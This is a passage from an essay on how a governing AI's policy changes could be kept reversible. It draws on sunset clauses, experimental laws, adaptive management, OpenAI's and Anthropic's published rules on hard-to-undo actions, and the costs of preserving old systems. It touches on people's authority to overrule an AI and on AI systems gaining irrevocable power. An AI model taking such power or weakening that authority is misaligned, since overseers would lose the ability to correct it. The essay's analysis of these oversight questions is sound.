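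A governing AI would also create far more renewals than any parliament could handle. If it made 1,000 changes a month and each expired after ten years, lawmakers would eventually face about 50 renewals every working day. They would probably approve most of them without reading them. If the AI decided on renewals itself, the expiry dates would hardly restrain it.

Expiry doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state either. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting how people behave after it ends. This is useful if the law led to good habits, but a harmful law could leave lasting habits too.

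### Experimental laws and adaptive management

An experimental law goes further than a sunset clause, because it is meant to produce evidence before lawmakers decide whether to keep it. But lawmakers can cut the experiment short for political reasons. France changed its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws of limited scope and duration. In 2007 it authorised a three-year trial of a new income supplement in some of its départements, but in December 2008 parliament voted to extend the supplement nationwide. In Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov found little connection between temporary laws and real experimentation.

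Ecologists developed a similar approach, called adaptive management, in the 1970s. Managers treat each decision about a forest, river or fishery as an experiment, measure the result and revise the next decision. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules each year using several competing models of the mallard population. After each annual count, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the count best. This approach suits duck hunting because results arrive within a year and managers can change the rules before the next season.

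Few attempts have gone that well. In 2007 the fisheries scientist Carl Walters reviewed about 100 and judged most of them failures because nobody carried out the planned experiment. He blamed insufficient funding for monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work. An AI could do much of the analysis and planning cheaply, but somebody would still have to fund years of measurement and accept that some places might get the worse policy.

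### What AI developers tell their models

The leading AI companies already publish rules about actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making a mistake while carrying it out. It tells the model to ask questions when an action depends on guesses about what the user wants, and to limit side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents that fill in the details of a task on their own. *OpenAI Model Spec Framework*, an outside summary by shtefai, describes the guidance as favouring reversible actions.

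Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, since that is when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while making its choices clear and easy to reverse. The document also calls for more caution when a harm would be harder to reverse, and warns against giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

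These rules mostly concern single tasks, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment. The reading course would probably satisfy them, since it destroys nothing, a ministry could approve it in advance, and schools could drop it the following term. Anthropic's warning about irrevocable power is relevant to deciding whether to appoint a governing AI, but not to noticing harm that builds up slowly from thousands of individually reversible decisions.

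### What a strict rule would prevent

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. A government may lose a town to flooding if it refuses to build a barrier because the concrete would be hard to remove. Attainable utility preservation gives inaction a penalty of zero by definition, so it would favour leaving the town exposed unless the reward for saving it outweighed the penalty for building the barrier. A fairer rule would compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

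Some good changes also work only if people trust them to last. Suppose a company borrows $100 million to build a wind farm and repays it over 20 years. At 5 per cent interest, it pays about $8.0 million a year. If lenders charge 8 per cent because the AI might withdraw the guaranteed price for the farm's electricity, it pays $10.2 million, or 27 per cent more. The government could keep the policy reversible by promising compensation, but that promise would have to be hard to break. Voting rights would also have to be hard to take away, as would people's authority to overrule the AI, which a reversibility requirement depends on.

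Keeping the old system available costs money as well. If it cost $200 million a year to keep enough judges, clerks and records to reopen the courts, the total over the nine-year delay would be $1.8 billion. With a 10 per cent chance that the new courts turn out to be worse, the spending is worthwhile only if going back would then save more than $18 billion. A government could justify that for courts or elections, but not for every form and parking rule, so it would have to choose what to preserve before knowing which changes were harmful.

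Even a change that passes the test can leave permanent damage. Dropping the reading course in its tenth year would not help the million pupils who had already taken it, though a cap on the speed of the rollout would have reduced their number. The government could compensate them for lost earnings if it could work out who was owed what, but it could not undo damage to people's health, or give a tenant back the home she lost because she had stopped believing a court would help her.
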